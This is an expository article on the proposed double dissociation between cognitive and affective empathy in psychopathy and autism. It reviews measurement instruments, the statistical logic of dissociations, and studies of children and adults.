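# Cognitive and affective empathy in psychopathy and autism: the double dissociation and what it implies for moral judgment and language models

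## The parts of empathy and what a double dissociation requires

Empathy is the capacity to understand what other people think and feel and to respond to it emotionally. Psychologists generally hold that it has separable parts, and much of their evidence comes from psychopathy and autism. Psychopathy is a personality construct that combines callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and antisocial conduct. Autism is a developmental condition that affects social communication and involves restricted, repetitive patterns of behaviour and interest. A widely repeated view holds that people with psychopathy understand other people's feelings well enough but do not share them, while autistic people share other people's feelings but struggle to work out what those feelings are or where they come from.

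Suppose a woman is crying at her desk. Her colleague Ruth knows that the woman's application for promotion failed this morning and could predict that she will skip the afternoon meeting, but feels nothing. Another colleague, Daniel, feels his mood sink and his throat tighten, but has no idea what has happened. If the double dissociation view is right, Ruth's pattern is typical of psychopathy and Daniel's of autism.

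### The components

Ruth is showing cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person thinks or feels without necessarily feeling anything oneself. Some authors call it perspective-taking. It overlaps heavily with theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, intentions and other mental states to people and use these to predict their behaviour. Daniel is showing affective empathy, also called affective resonance, which means coming to feel something that matches another person's feeling or arises from it.

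Researchers often include three other things in cognitive or affective empathy. Empathic concern is caring about another person's welfare and wanting it to improve. A third colleague, Mina, might feel no sadness and know nothing about the promotion but still want the crying woman to be all right. Personal distress is self-focused discomfort at another person's suffering. Daniel would show it if the crying made him so uneasy that he left the room to feel better himself. Emotion recognition is correctly naming a feeling from a face, a voice or a posture. Daniel may recognize that the woman is sad without knowing why, while Ruth may have read the bad news in an email and know how she feels without seeing her face.

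Researchers disagree about where the boundaries lie. Utanğaç and Lander (2026), in *Facial emotion recognition, empathy & psychopathic traits*, cite a review that counted 43 distinct definitions of empathy. Some of the disagreements are harmless, but two can reverse a result.

First, researchers classify empathic concern differently. Shalev, Eran and Uzefovsky (2023), in *Empathic disequilibrium as a new framework for understanding individual differences in psychopathology*, count both concern and personal distress as emotional empathy, while other researchers keep concern separate. Harrison, Brownlow and colleagues (2020), in *Empathy Measurement in Autistic and Non-autistic Adults*, describe an earlier study in which autistic adults matched non-autistic adults on concern and scored higher on distress. A researcher who measures affective empathy by concern alone would conclude from those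 data that autism leaves it intact, while one who adds the two scores could conclude that autism raises it. Harrison and colleagues interpret the higher distress score as greater empathy, which is debatable because a person can be upset by someone's tears without sharing the feeling behind them.

Emotion recognition is harder to classify. Harrison and colleagues assign it to the cognitive side, though they note that earlier researchers put it on the affective side. Blair (2005), in *Responding to the emotions of others*, treats poor recognition of frightened faces as evidence of an emotional deficit. So when a psychopathic man mislabels a frightened face, his error supports the standard view if recognition counts as affective, but counts against it if recognition counts as cognitive.

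### Psychopathy, autism and alexithymia

The usual measure of psychopathy in prisons is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), developed by the psychologist Robert Hare. A trained rater uses an interview and the prisoner's file to score each of 20 items 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. Some items concern personality, such as lack of remorse, and others concern conduct, such as juvenile delinquency. Two prisoners with the same total can therefore differ a good deal in how callous they are.

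Studies of the general population rely on questionnaires. Shalev and colleagues used two parts of the Self-Report Psychopathy Scale, callous affect and interpersonal manipulation, with 16 items each. Utanğaç and Lander used the Psychopathic Personality Traits Scale-Revised, which contains no items about crime. Two of its four subscales concern the respondent's ability to share and to understand other people's emotions, so a correlation between this scale and an empathy questionnaire is partly a correlation between two sets of empathy items. The PCL-R has a milder version of the same problem, because lack of empathy is one of its criteria.

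Callous-unemotional traits in children are low guilt, low concern for others and shallow emotion. Researchers treat these traits as the childhood counterpart of psychopathy's affective side and usually measure them with ratings from parents, teachers or the children themselves.

Clinicians diagnose autism from a person's developmental history and observed behaviour. Researchers studying the general population instead use trait questionnaires, mainly the Autism-Spectrum Quotient. The 28-item version that Shalev and colleagues used gives separate scores for social behaviour and for fascination with numbers and patterns. Someone who scores high on such a questionnaire may be far from meeting the criteria for a diagnosis, and the same is true of high scorers on self-report psychopathy scales.

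Alexithymia is difficulty in identifying and describing one's own feelings. It is common in autistic people but is not part of autism. Researchers mostly measure it with the Toronto Alexithymia Scale, a 20-item self-report questionnaire. People who cannot tell what they are feeling can hardly report whether they share someone else's feelings. A low affective empathy score in an autistic sample may therefore come from its alexithymic members and have little to do with autism.

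### The instruments

The Interpersonal Reactivity Index (IRI), which the psychologist Mark Davis published in 1980, consists of 28 statements that respondents rate on a five-point scale. Its four subscales, with seven items each, are perspective taking (the habit of looking at things from another person's point of view), fantasy (absorption in the lives of fictional characters), empathic concern, and personal distress. Many researchers add perspective taking and fantasy into a cognitive score and the other two into an affective one. Fantasy is an odd fit for the cognitive score, because getting absorbed in a novel is very different from working out why someone is upset.

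Simon Baron-Cohen and Sally Wheelwright introduced the Empathy Quotient in 2004. It yields a single score because they considered the cognitive and affective components too closely linked to separate. Autistic adults score lower on it than other adults, but a low score could come from either component, so this result is not evidence for or against a dissociation between them.

Harrison and colleagues reviewed 19 self-report empathy measures and recommended none of them in their current form. Five had good evidence of inadequate properties, and the other 14 had serious gaps in their evidence. The reviewers estimate that 40 per cent of the items in the Empathy Quotient and 43 per cent of those in the IRI contain non-literal phrases, such as "pick up" in the sense of notice, which autistic people may find harder to understand. Their larger complaint is that hardly anyone had checked measurement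 invariance, which means that the same score stands for the same level of empathy in autistic and non-autistic people. Without that check, a difference in scores may reflect how the two groups read the questions.

The Multifaceted Empathy Test avoids part of this problem by setting a task. Participants look at 40 photographs of people in emotional situations, half pleasant and half unpleasant. For each photograph, they choose which of four words describes the person's state, and their cognitive score is the number of correct choices (10 would be chance). They then rate from 0 to 9 how strongly they empathise with the person, and their affective score is the average rating. The affective score still relies on self-report, but each rating is about a particular picture.

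The evidence on the cognitive half of the claim differs depending on whether people take a test or describe themselves. Utanğaç and Lander gave 227 adults both this test and a questionnaire with separate cognitive and affective scales. Participants with more psychopathic traits rated their own cognitive empathy lower but did no worse at choosing the right word. The null result deserves some caution, because the cognitive score had a modest internal consistency of 0.60 and a noisy measure weakens any correlation. Still, Utanğaç and Lander also cite a meta-analysis in which self-reported cognitive empathy explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in performance on behavioural tests, which suggests that people are poor judges of how well they read others.

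False-belief tasks test theory of mind more directly. In the best-known version, a doll puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and a second doll moves the marble to a box. The child must say where the first doll will look for the marble when she returns. To answer "in the basket", the child must distinguish where the doll believes the marble is from where it actually is. Most typically developing children pass by about age five, so the basic task is of little use with adults.

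For adults, many researchers use the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. Participants see photographs of the eye region of faces (36 in the standard version) and choose which of four words fits what the person is thinking or feeling. One reason to doubt the test's validity is that the photographs came from magazines, so nobody knew what the people in them had been feeling, and the designers settled the right answers by agreement among judges. Some of the words are also uncommon, which gives people with large vocabularies an advantage. The task involves no reasoning about beliefs or causes, so a good score may reflect emotion recognition and vocabulary more than theory of mind.

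### Blair's statement of the claim

The modern claim owes most to James Blair, then at the US National Institute of Mental Health. In his 2005 review, he argued that "empathy" is a lay term for several functions with partly separate brain systems. He named three: cognitive empathy, which he equated with theory of mind; motor empathy, the automatic mimicry of other people's expressions and movements; and emotional empathy, the response to emotional displays or to being told, for example, that an acquaintance has lost his house. Blair reviewed the evidence on each function in psychopathy and autism and concluded that the deficits doubly dissociate.

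His evidence was uneven. For autism, he cited a theory-of-mind impairment that many studies had replicated, and problems with imitation, which he took as a sign of impaired motor empathy. Autistic children had usually recognised facial expressions normally once researchers matched the groups for verbal mental age, and he called the evidence of impaired emotional empathy weak. For psychopathy, he cited reduced bodily responses to other people's distress and poor recognition of fearful faces, and he suspected that this insensitivity is central to the disorder. Three of four studies had found no theory-of-mind impairment, and he set the fourth aside because it had used an unusual measure. To his knowledge, nobody had formally tested motor empathy in psychopathy.

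Both "intact" findings thus rested on a lack of evidence for a deficit. Blair repeated the argument in 2008 and added a second division, between the amygdala's role in learning which things are good or bad and its role in other aspects of social cognition. By then the contrast had also appeared in clinical writing. *Differential diagnosis of psychopathy and autism spectrum disorders in adults* summed it up as "insensitivity" in psychopathy and "innocence" in autism.

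### The logic of double dissociation

A double dissociation is a pattern in which one person or group is impaired on ability A but not on B, and another is impaired on B but not on A. The neuropsychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the notion under that name in 1955 because he was concerned that tests differ in difficulty. Suppose that damage to the temporal lobes leaves a patient unable to tell shapes apart by sight but still able to do so by touch. This part of the brain may serve vision in particular, or the visual test may just be more demanding, so that damage of any kind would affect it first. The explanation based on difficulty is much harder to defend if a second patient, with damage elsewhere, does well on the visual test and poorly on the touch test.

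*Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) describes two real cases. After surgery on both temporal lobes, the patient HM could still repeat six digits in order but could not commit new events to long-term memory. After a head injury, the patient KF could recall only the first of two digits but learned new material normally. In the dominant model of the 1960s, all information passed through short-term memory before reaching long-term memory. That model was compatible with HM's case but ruled out KF's.

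Tim Shallice, whose 1988 book set out the method in detail, graded single dissociations by strength. In the classical form, a patient performs normally on one task and badly on the other. In the strong form, both scores fall below normal, but one is far worse. In a trend dissociation, one score is reliably but only slightly worse than the other. The textbook double dissociation consists of two classical dissociations in opposite directions. The usual claim about psychopathy and autism is of this kind, since it holds that each group has one ability intact and the other impaired.

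Even a clean double dissociation does not prove that two mechanisms are separate. Davies describes the step from the dissociation to separate mechanisms as an inference to the best explanation, which a better explanation can always overturn. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* notes a related dispute over whether the method presupposes that the mind consists of modules.

The method is also harder to apply to psychopathy and autism than to brain injuries. Teuber's patients had ordinary brains until they were injured, and cognitive neuropsychologists assume that an injury can remove components of the normal system but cannot add new ones. Psychopathy and autism both begin in childhood, and a person who grows up without easy access to some skill may develop a substitute for it. For example, an autistic adult may use deliberate reasoning to pass a theory-of-mind test that other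 people answer immediately. The claim also concerns group averages, whereas much of the classical work studied single patients, partly because people with the same diagnosis may not have the same deficit.

### A worked example, and how it can mislead

In an invented example, three groups take a test of cognitive empathy and a test of affective empathy. Both tests are scored from 0 to 100, and scores within each group have a standard deviation of 10.

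| Group (invented scores) | Cognitive test | Affective test |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 80 | 80 |
| Psychopathy | 79 | 60 |
| Autism | 61 | 78 |

The psychopathy group scores about the same as the comparison group on the cognitive test but 20 points lower on the affective one. The autism group scores about the same as the comparison group on the affective test but 19 points lower on the cognitive one. The two clinical groups also cross over, with the psychopathy group scoring 18 points higher than the autism group on the cognitive test and 18 points lower on the affective test. With reliable tests and enough participants, this would be an ideal double dissociation.

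If the cognitive test is too easy, the comparison group might average 98 and the psychopathy group 97. This is a ceiling effect, and it can hide a real weakness in the psychopathy group. *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research* (Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2003) describes how performance on well-practised tasks stays near the top until a person has lost much of the underlying capacity, and then drops sharply. Blair used the same idea to explain why children with psychopathic tendencies had trouble recognising sad faces but adults with psychopathy mostly did not. He argued that sad faces are easy for adults to recognise, and he explained normal recognition of happy faces in a similar way. This is reasonable, but it applies equally to his other null results, because an easy theory-of-mind test can also hide a problem with theory of mind.

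A second mistake is to read "not significantly different" as "intact". Suppose a study compares 20 people in a psychopathy group with 20 in a comparison group, using tests with a standard deviation of 10 points. The psychopathy group scores 8 points lower on the affective test, which is statistically significant (p is about 0.02), and 4 points lower on the cognitive test, which is not (p is about 0.21). This does not show that cognitive empathy is intact. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the cognitive difference runs from about 2 points in the psychopathy group's favour to about 10 points against it, so the data are compatible with a deficit of a full standard deviation. A study of this size would miss a true deficit of half a standard deviation about two times in three. The results also do not show that the two deficits differ from each other. If the tests correlate at 0.5, the 4-point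 difference between the deficits is not significant either (p is again about 0.21).

The same error occurs in studies of single patients. Crawford and Garthwaite (2005), in *Evaluation of Criteria for Classical Dissociations in Single-Case Studies*, simulated the conventional rule, under which a patient shows a dissociation if one score is impaired and the other is within normal limits. The rule often misclassified healthy people as showing a dissociation. It misclassified simulated patients with equal deficits on both tasks even more often, because one score can fall just below the cut-off and the other just above it. Crawford and Garthwaite therefore also required the difference between the two scores to be unusual compared with the differences seen in healthy people, a criterion that Crawford, Garthwaite and Gray had set out earlier in *Wanted*.

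*Simple dissociations for a higher-powered neuropsychology* goes further and argues that only the gap is logically necessary. That may be enough to show that two abilities are separable, but the claim about psychopathy is also that cognitive empathy is intact, which needs positive evidence. Bayesian tests are one way to get it, because they can weigh evidence for no difference as well as against it. *Evidence for normal novel object recognition abilities in developmental prosopagnosia* also used these tests in studying people with a lifelong difficulty in recognising faces.

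How unusual a gap between two scores is depends on how strongly the tests correlate. If cognitive and affective scores correlate at 0.5 in the invented example, a 10-point gap within one person is one standard deviation from the average gap, which is common. At a correlation of 0.9, the same gap is more than two standard deviations from the average. Unreliable tests lower the correlation, and Bates and colleagues warn that this makes spurious dissociations more likely.

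The last mistake is to treat a difference in profile as a crossover. In another invented example, the autism group scores 65 on the cognitive test and 75 on the affective test, and the psychopathy group scores 60 and 50. Each group is weaker on a different test, so a graph of the two profiles looks like the textbook pattern, but the autism group does better on both tests. Bates and colleagues show how damage to a single capacity can produce this result. They imagine one patient who has lost 25 per cent of a general resource, such as attention, and another who has lost 70 per cent. Performance on one task falls steadily as the resource declines, while performance on a second task holds up under small losses and then collapses. The mildly affected patient does better on the second task than on the first, and the badly affected patient does the reverse, so the pattern doesn't require two separate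 abilities.

Measures of imbalance within a person are ambiguous in the same way. Shalev and colleagues study empathic disequilibrium, the gap between a person's cognitive and affective empathy. In their general-population sample, people whose cognitive empathy exceeded their affective empathy reported more psychopathic tendencies and more non-social autistic traits, while social autistic traits went with the opposite imbalance. An imbalance shows which ability is relatively stronger, but a person can have it with both abilities high or both low.

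Davies, following Shallice, explains that excluding the single-capacity explanation requires comparing the two groups with each other on each test. The psychopathy group must do significantly better than the autism group on the cognitive test and significantly worse on the affective one. This crossover can be detected only if both groups take the same tests, but Blair assembled his double dissociation from separate studies of the two conditions, each with its own tests and comparison group.

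## Studies that test psychopathy and autism side by side

In *Feeling, caring, knowing* (2010), Jones, Happé and colleagues aimed to directly compare boys with psychopathic tendencies and autistic boys for the first time. Both groups answered the same questions about feeling and caring and did the same theory-of-mind tasks, and the results appeared to match Blair's double dissociation. Later comparisons have mostly used students or children from the general population, and their results fit the pattern less well.

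### The comparison of 96 boys

Jones and colleagues recruited 110 boys aged 9 to 16 from mainstream schools, schools for boys with emotional and behavioural difficulties, and special units for autistic pupils. They excluded eight boys for low IQ and six whom teachers rated as callous but not badly behaved, which left 96. Of these, 21 had a clinical diagnosis of autism. The researchers used teachers' ratings to sort the others into three groups: 21 boys had both conduct problems and high callous-unemotional traits (the psychopathic tendencies group), 23 had conduct problems only, and 31 had neither. Including boys with only conduct problems let the researchers test whether any deficit simply goes with bad behaviour.

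Two questionnaires measured the boys' affective responses. In one, each boy imagined being aggressive towards another boy in eight short stories. In some he was retaliating, and in others he wanted something the other boy had. He rated from 1 to 4 how much he would care about being punished, making the victim feel bad, feeling bad himself, and being in charge. In the other questionnaire, he rated how strongly he would feel a named emotion in various situations, such as guilt after mocking a quiet girl until she cried.

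The cognitive tasks were a false-belief story and four animations. In the story, a boy hides some shared chocolate in his bag while a girl is out of the room. Participants said where she thinks the chocolate is. They then learned that she had watched him through the window without his knowing, and said where he thinks she will look. The second question is harder because it concerns a belief about a belief. In the animations, a large red triangle and a small blue one move as if one were, for example, tricking the other. Participants described what had happened and earned points for how much deliberate intention they attributed to the triangles and how well their descriptions fitted the story the designers intended.

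| Mean score (standard deviation) | Comparison | Psychopathic tendencies | Autism | Conduct problems only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False-belief story (maximum 14) | 13.93 (0.27) | 14.00 (0.00) | 13.2 (1.51) | 13.65 (0.99) |
| Animations: intention (maximum 20) | 13.75 (2.19) | 12.26 (2.68) | 11.19 (2.90) | 13.16 (2.57) |
| Animations: fit (maximum 8) | 4.42 (1.10) | 3.95 (1.65) | 3.93 (1.44) | 4.26 (1.48) |
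| Own fear (maximum 4) | 2.90 (0.70) | 2.28 (0.89) | 3.09 (0.70) | 2.54 (0.87) |
| Own guilt (maximum 4) | 3.35 (0.59) | 2.89 (0.81) | 3.43 (0.57) | 3.27 (0.84) |

In the stories where aggression was a way to get something, boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less than comparison boys about the victim's feelings (p = 0.02) and more about being in charge (p = 0.01). They also expected to feel less bad about their behaviour than autistic boys did (p = 0.02). In the stories about retaliation, the only significant difference was that boys with psychopathic tendencies cared less than comparison boys about being punished. They reported less fear than comparison or autistic boys.

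Autistic boys did not differ significantly from comparison boys on any of these affective questions, but they scored lower on the false-belief story and attributed less intention to the triangles. Boys with psychopathic tendencies did not differ significantly from comparison boys on either task, and Jones and colleagues concluded that these boys are good at knowing what someone else is thinking.

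### What the scores can support

The false-belief story gives only weak support to that conclusion. Every boy in the psychopathic tendencies group got full marks, so the task was too easy to reveal a weakness, as Jones and colleagues acknowledge. The autistic boys lost less than one point out of 14 on average. Their larger standard deviation suggests that most of them also scored at or near the maximum and a few lost several points.

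The claim that theory of mind is intact in psychopathy therefore depends on the animations. On the intention score, the autistic boys averaged 2.56 points below the comparison boys (about 1.0 standard deviation), and the boys with psychopathic tendencies averaged 1.49 points below them (about 0.6 standard deviations). The deficit in the boys with psychopathic tendencies is moderate by the usual conventions, and more than half the size of the autistic boys' deficit.

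The 0.6 gap was not significant because the groups were small and the statistical test was strict. Judging from the published statistics, only about 81 boys contributed animation scores. If the missing boys were spread evenly, the test compared about 18 boys with psychopathic tendencies with about 26 comparison boys. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gap then runs from about zero to about 1.2 standard deviations, so the data are compatible with no deficit or with one as large as the autistic boys'. Jones and colleagues also corrected for comparing four groups, which is good practice but makes real differences harder to detect. With that correction, a study of this size would detect a true gap of 0.6 only about one time in four.

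Lower IQ might explain some of the gap. The boys with psychopathic tendencies had an average IQ of 87, against 100 in the comparison group, and describing an animation aloud takes verbal skill. Even so, the result is weak evidence that the ability is intact.

Boys with psychopathic tendencies scored about 0.65 standard deviations below comparison boys on the guilt ratings, and this difference was not significant either. Jones and colleagues call it a trend and suggest that the questionnaire was not sensitive enough, perhaps because some boys gave the answers they thought adults wanted. They may be right, but then the similar gap on the animations could also be a real deficit that the study was too small to confirm.

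Comparing the two clinical groups directly only partly supports a crossover. Boys with psychopathic tendencies all got the maximum score on the false-belief story, significantly better than autistic boys. They scored only about 0.4 standard deviations higher on the animations, which was not significant, and the two groups had nearly the same fit score. Boys with psychopathic tendencies reported significantly less fear than autistic boys and expected to feel less bad about their behaviour. They also cared significantly less about the victim than the comparison boys did, but did not differ significantly from autistic boys on this measure.

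The affective questions may also not have measured affective empathy. Asking a boy how much he would care about hurting someone measures empathic concern, and asking how frightened he would be measures his own fear. Neither question shows whether he feels sad when he sees that someone else is sad. The answers were self-reports, and some boys may have wanted to seem tough. However, teachers rated callousness and the boys rated how much they would care, so the link between the two ratings cannot come from one person filling in both forms. The stories also stated what the victim felt, so autistic boys could not lose points for failing to work it out.

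Jones and colleagues argue that the affective deficit is specific to boys with psychopathic tendencies, because boys with only conduct problems did not differ from comparison boys. That conclusion requires a significant difference between the boys with psychopathic tendencies and those with only conduct problems, and they report none on the affective questions. On fear, the boys with only conduct problems scored slightly closer to the boys with psychopathic tendencies than to the comparison boys.

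Better evidence for the crossover comes from a German study by Schwenck and colleagues (2012), summarised in the systematic review *The relationship between psychopathy and autism* (Maguire, Warman and colleagues, 2024). Its 192 boys, aged 6 to 17, included 55 who were autistic, 36 who had conduct disorder with high callous-unemotional traits, and 67 who were typically developing. The callous boys were less emotionally affected by film scenes than every other group, but they showed no deficit in recognising emotions or taking another person's perspective. The autistic boys had difficulties with cognitive empathy. Because of its sample size, the study was much more likely than Jones and colleagues' to detect a moderate cognitive deficit in the callous boys if they had one.

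### Feeling and caring in adults

Lockwood, Bird and colleagues (2013), in *Dissecting empathy*, looked for the same pattern in 110 adults from the general population, most of them in their early twenties. Questionnaires measured their psychopathic, autistic and alexithymic traits. In the cognitive task, participants again described animated triangles. In the affective task, they looked at photographs of sad, frightened, angry, happy and neutral faces and rated their own feelings on a nine-point scale of drawings that ran from a smiling face to a sad one. The study counted feeling worse after seeing a negative expression as affective resonance. This makes sense for sad faces but less for angry ones, because a person who feels bad when a stranger glares at them is probably not sharing the stranger's anger.

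| Correlation with task score | Affective task | Animations |
|---|---|---|
| Psychopathic traits | −0.26 | −0.05 |
| Autistic traits | −0.10 | −0.21 |

The correlations of −0.26 and −0.21 are significant and the other two are not, but a double dissociation also requires the correlations to differ from each other. In a standard test for correlations from the same sample, psychopathic traits are not significantly more closely related to the affective task than autistic traits are (p ≈ 0.18), and autistic traits are not significantly more closely related to the animations than psychopathic traits are (p ≈ 0.17). Psychopathic traits are significantly more closely related to the affective task than to the animations (p ≈ 0.04). These data therefore give some support to the claim about psychopathy and less to the claim about autism.

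The associations are also weak. Psychopathic traits account for about 7 per cent of the variation in affective scores, and autistic traits for about 4 per cent of the variation in animation scores. The near-zero correlation between psychopathic traits and animation scores is more informative than the null result in the 96 boys, because its 95 per cent confidence interval (about −0.23 to 0.14) includes only weak correlations. But the participants were healthy adults with an average IQ of 117, and the results may not hold for prisoners with severe psychopathy.

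Lockwood and colleagues also tested whether alexithymia explained these associations. People with more alexithymic traits responded less to the faces, even after controlling for psychopathic and autistic traits. Alexithymia did not explain the link between psychopathic traits and weaker responses. When the researchers controlled for alexithymia, the link between autistic traits and poorer animation scores weakened slightly and was no longer significant (p = 0.065), and autistic traits had almost no relationship with the affective task. This fits the suspicion that low affective scores in autistic samples come largely from participants with alexithymia.

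Other studies of adults in Maguire and colleagues' review had broadly similar results. Oliver and colleagues tested 90 people and found that those with more psychopathic traits showed less concern and shared other people's feelings less, but identified those feelings just as accurately. Autistic traits were unrelated to every measure, possibly because the cognitive test was too easy. Vyas and colleagues screened 828 students and selected those with extreme scores. Students high in psychopathic traits scored lower on affective empathy than those low in them, but similarly on cognitive empathy. Students high in autistic traits scored lower on perspective taking, higher on personal distress, and about the same on concern.

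Jones and colleagues measured caring, and Lockwood and colleagues measured something closer to feeling. Brazil, Kurganov and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the two in *Feeling, Caring, Knowing Revisited*. They gave 884 college students questionnaires about psychopathic and autistic traits and about three components of empathy: feeling what others feel, knowing what they feel, and caring about it. When the other components were held constant statistically, psychopathic traits were associated with less caring and autistic traits with less knowing, while feeling was not associated with either set of traits.

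If this is right, the standard view misdescribes psychopathy. Ruth, who understood why her colleague was crying and felt nothing, would be a poor example of psychopathy, and a better one would be a man who feels a pang when he sees a colleague crying but does not care what happens to her.

This conclusion calls for caution for two reasons. First, people who care more about others also tend to share their feelings more, and the model does not attribute this overlap to either component. People with more psychopathic traits could therefore share others' feelings less in everyday life, even though sharing feelings adds nothing to the prediction once caring is known. Second, psychopathy and empathy questionnaires overlap in content, which creates part of the link between psychopathic traits and low caring. Lockwood and colleagues did not measure caring, so their study cannot settle the matter,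 while Oliver and colleagues found both less caring and less sharing of feelings.

### Results that do not fit the pattern

Vilas, Reniers and Ludlow (2021), in *An Investigation of Behavioural and Self-Reported Cognitive Empathy Deficits in Adolescents*, used a more realistic test of cognitive empathy. They filmed young adults talking about emotional events in their lives, such as a break-up or a good exam grade. Each speaker then watched the film and rated how positive or negative they had felt while talking. Viewers rated the speaker's feelings continuously as the film played, and a viewer's accuracy was the correlation between the two sets of ratings. The right answer comes from the person in the film, unlike in the Reading the Mind in the Eyes test. In a trial with 59 students, the average accuracy was 0.62.

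The main study compared 27 autistic adolescents, 27 typically developing ones and 17 with behavioural difficulties. Average accuracy was 0.53 in the autistic group, 0.57 in the typically developing group and 0.47 in the group with behavioural difficulties, and the overall difference was not significant. The group with behavioural difficulties scored about 0.65 standard deviations below the typically developing group, roughly twice the autistic group's shortfall, although the standard view predicts that the autistic group should do worst.

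The questionnaire results did not show a dissociation either. Both clinical groups rated their own cognitive empathy lower than the typically developing group did. The three groups did not differ significantly in affective empathy, although the group with behavioural difficulties also had the lowest average on this measure, again by about 0.65 standard deviations.

The design limits what these results can show about psychopathy. Adolescents were placed in the third group because they attended an institution for behavioural difficulties, and only 8 of the 12 with scores on a psychopathic traits questionnaire were above its cut-off. The groups also differed in sex and age. Twenty of the 27 typically developing participants were girls, compared with only 4 of the 27 autistic participants, and the group with behavioural difficulties was about a year younger than the others. Vilas and colleagues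 adjusted for both factors, but such adjustments are unreliable when the groups overlap so little. The task also measures how well viewers track whether someone feels good or bad, which they can do without understanding why the person feels that way.

Georgiou, Shalev and colleagues (2026), in *Empathic Disequilibrium in Autistic Traits and CU Traits*, studied the balance between cognitive and affective empathy in 163 Cypriot children aged 4 to 10. Simply subtracting one score from the other would treat a child who is low on both kinds of empathy like one who is high on both. Response-surface analysis keeps these children apart. It starts with an equation that predicts a trait from cognitive empathy (C) and affective empathy (A):

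trait = b₀ + b₁C + b₂A + b₃C² + b₄CA + b₅A²

The result can be pictured as a landscape. A child's position on the ground depends on the two empathy scores, and the height of the land at that point is the predicted level of the trait. The researchers then look at how the height changes along two diagonal paths:

- Along the first path, both kinds of empathy rise together. The slope, b₁ + b₂, shows how the trait changes with overall empathy.
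- Along the other path, cognitive empathy rises and affective empathy falls by the same amount, so the total stays the same and only the balance changes. The slope here is b₁ − b₂.

The squared and multiplied terms allow each path to curve. A hill-shaped path, for example, means that the trait is highest in children whose two scores are balanced. Georgiou and colleagues ran the analysis separately for autistic traits and callous-unemotional traits, each time controlling for the other trait, age and gender.

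Autistic traits were higher in children whose affective empathy exceeded their cognitive empathy (p = 0.02) and did not vary significantly with overall empathy. This agrees with the standard view, though "imbalance" may suggest more than the data show. The slope for balance is the difference between two coefficients, so low cognitive empathy alone can produce it. The published slopes imply a coefficient of about −31 for cognitive empathy and about +12 for affective empathy, so autistic traits were more strongly associated with low cognitive empathy than with high affective empathy.

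Callous-unemotional traits were higher in children with less empathy overall, but showed no linear trend towards either kind of imbalance between cognitive and affective empathy (p = 0.81). Children with an imbalance in either direction had fewer of these traits than children with balanced scores. This contradicts the standard view, which predicts that the traits are highest in children whose cognitive empathy exceeds their affective empathy. The standard view also predicts that cognitive empathy is intact in children with these traits, but the traits correlated more strongly with cognitive empathy (−0.46) than with affective empathy (−0.23).

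All of these scores came from parents, about 90 per cent of them mothers. A parent who thinks of their child as cold may rate the child low on understanding others' feelings, sharing them and caring about them. Georgiou and colleagues cite a critic who argues that the cognitive scale in their empathy questionnaire mainly measures coldheartedness. If so, the correlation of −0.46 is close to a correlation of callousness with itself, and it is weak evidence about whether callous children can work out what others feel.

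Age may matter too, because cognitive empathy matures later than affective empathy. Jones and colleagues cite a study in which boys under nine with more callous-unemotional traits had more difficulty identifying feelings, as rated by their parents. Some callous children may be slow to develop this skill and then catch up. A 2019 analysis had already linked callous-unemotional traits with low cognitive and affective empathy, but it apparently used the same 163 children, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

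### People with both conditions

Some of the autistic boys in Jones and colleagues' study may also have had psychopathic tendencies, which would make the two groups harder to compare. Teachers rated the autistic boys higher on callous-unemotional traits (an average of 26.8) than the comparison boys (20.0), and the ratings varied widely. If the autistic boys' ratings were roughly normally distributed, about three in ten were above 32, the cut-off used to define the psychopathic tendencies group.

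In *Autism spectrum disorder and psychopathy* (2006), Rogers, Viding and colleagues asked whether callousness in autistic people is part of autism or a separate problem. They studied 28 autistic boys selected for difficult and aggressive behaviour. According to Maguire and colleagues, the boys' psychopathic traits were unrelated to the severity of their autism or to their performance on theory-of-mind tasks. The boys with high callous-unemotional traits were worse than the others at recognising sadness, but not fear. They also did worse on the moral/conventional task, which tests whether someone treats harmful acts as wrong regardless of rules and authority. Rogers and colleagues called this combination a "double hit", meaning that these boys have the difficulties of autism and, separately, those of psychopathy.

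A study of 642 pairs of twins, also in Maguire and colleagues' review, supports the idea that the conditions have largely separate origins. Most of the genetic influences on psychopathic tendencies were unrelated to autistic traits. But the traits often occur together in children, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.60 in three general-population samples. The two highest correlations came from samples selected partly for low empathy, which may have inflated them. Correlations are generally lower in adults from the general population. Two studies found no significant correlation, a survey of 723 people found a correlation of 0.19, and Lockwood and colleagues found one of 0.24.

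Estimates of how many autistic people have marked callous-unemotional traits vary widely. In *Callous–unemotional traits in adolescents with autism spectrum disorder*, Carter Leno, Charman and colleagues (2015) used parents' reports on 92 autistic adolescents and found that 51 per cent scored above a cut-off that about 6 per cent of the general population would exceed. A later study of 211 young people used a different questionnaire and found a rate of 22 per cent.

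The questionnaires may partly measure autism. The Inventory of Callous-Unemotional Traits, for example, includes items on whether a child expresses feelings openly, and an autistic child may feel a great deal without showing it. Maguire and colleagues point out that nobody has validated this inventory in autistic children. Carter Leno and colleagues found, however, that autistic children with high scores had particular trouble recognising fear, as callous children without autism do, so their scores probably reflect more than a lack of outward emotion.

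The same ambiguity affects ratings of offenders. *Few Differences in the Externalizing and Criminal History of Young Violent Offenders* found similar total psychopathy scores in offenders with and without autism, but the autistic group scored higher on shallow affect and lack of remorse. Soderstrom and colleagues rated 100 people in a Swedish forensic clinic on the PCL-R and found that autistic traits were associated with the items on unemotionality but not with those on deceit and manipulation. These ratings may reflect callousness in some autistic offenders and, in others, a rater's failure to notice remorse.

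Having both conditions could make empathy worse in two ways. If the two deficits add up, a child with both should do worse than a child with either one alone. If each condition also makes the other more damaging, the combined deficit should be larger than the sum of the two. Pasalich and colleagues studied 134 young children with conduct problems and found that autistic and callous-unemotional traits were each associated with lower parent-rated cognitive empathy. In *Autistic traits and positive psychotic experiences modulate the association of psychopathic tendencies*, Gillespie, Mitchell and Abu-Akel (2017) say this study failed to find a double hit because there was no extra deficit beyond the sum. But that result fits Rogers and colleagues' idea, which predicts two separate effects that add up.

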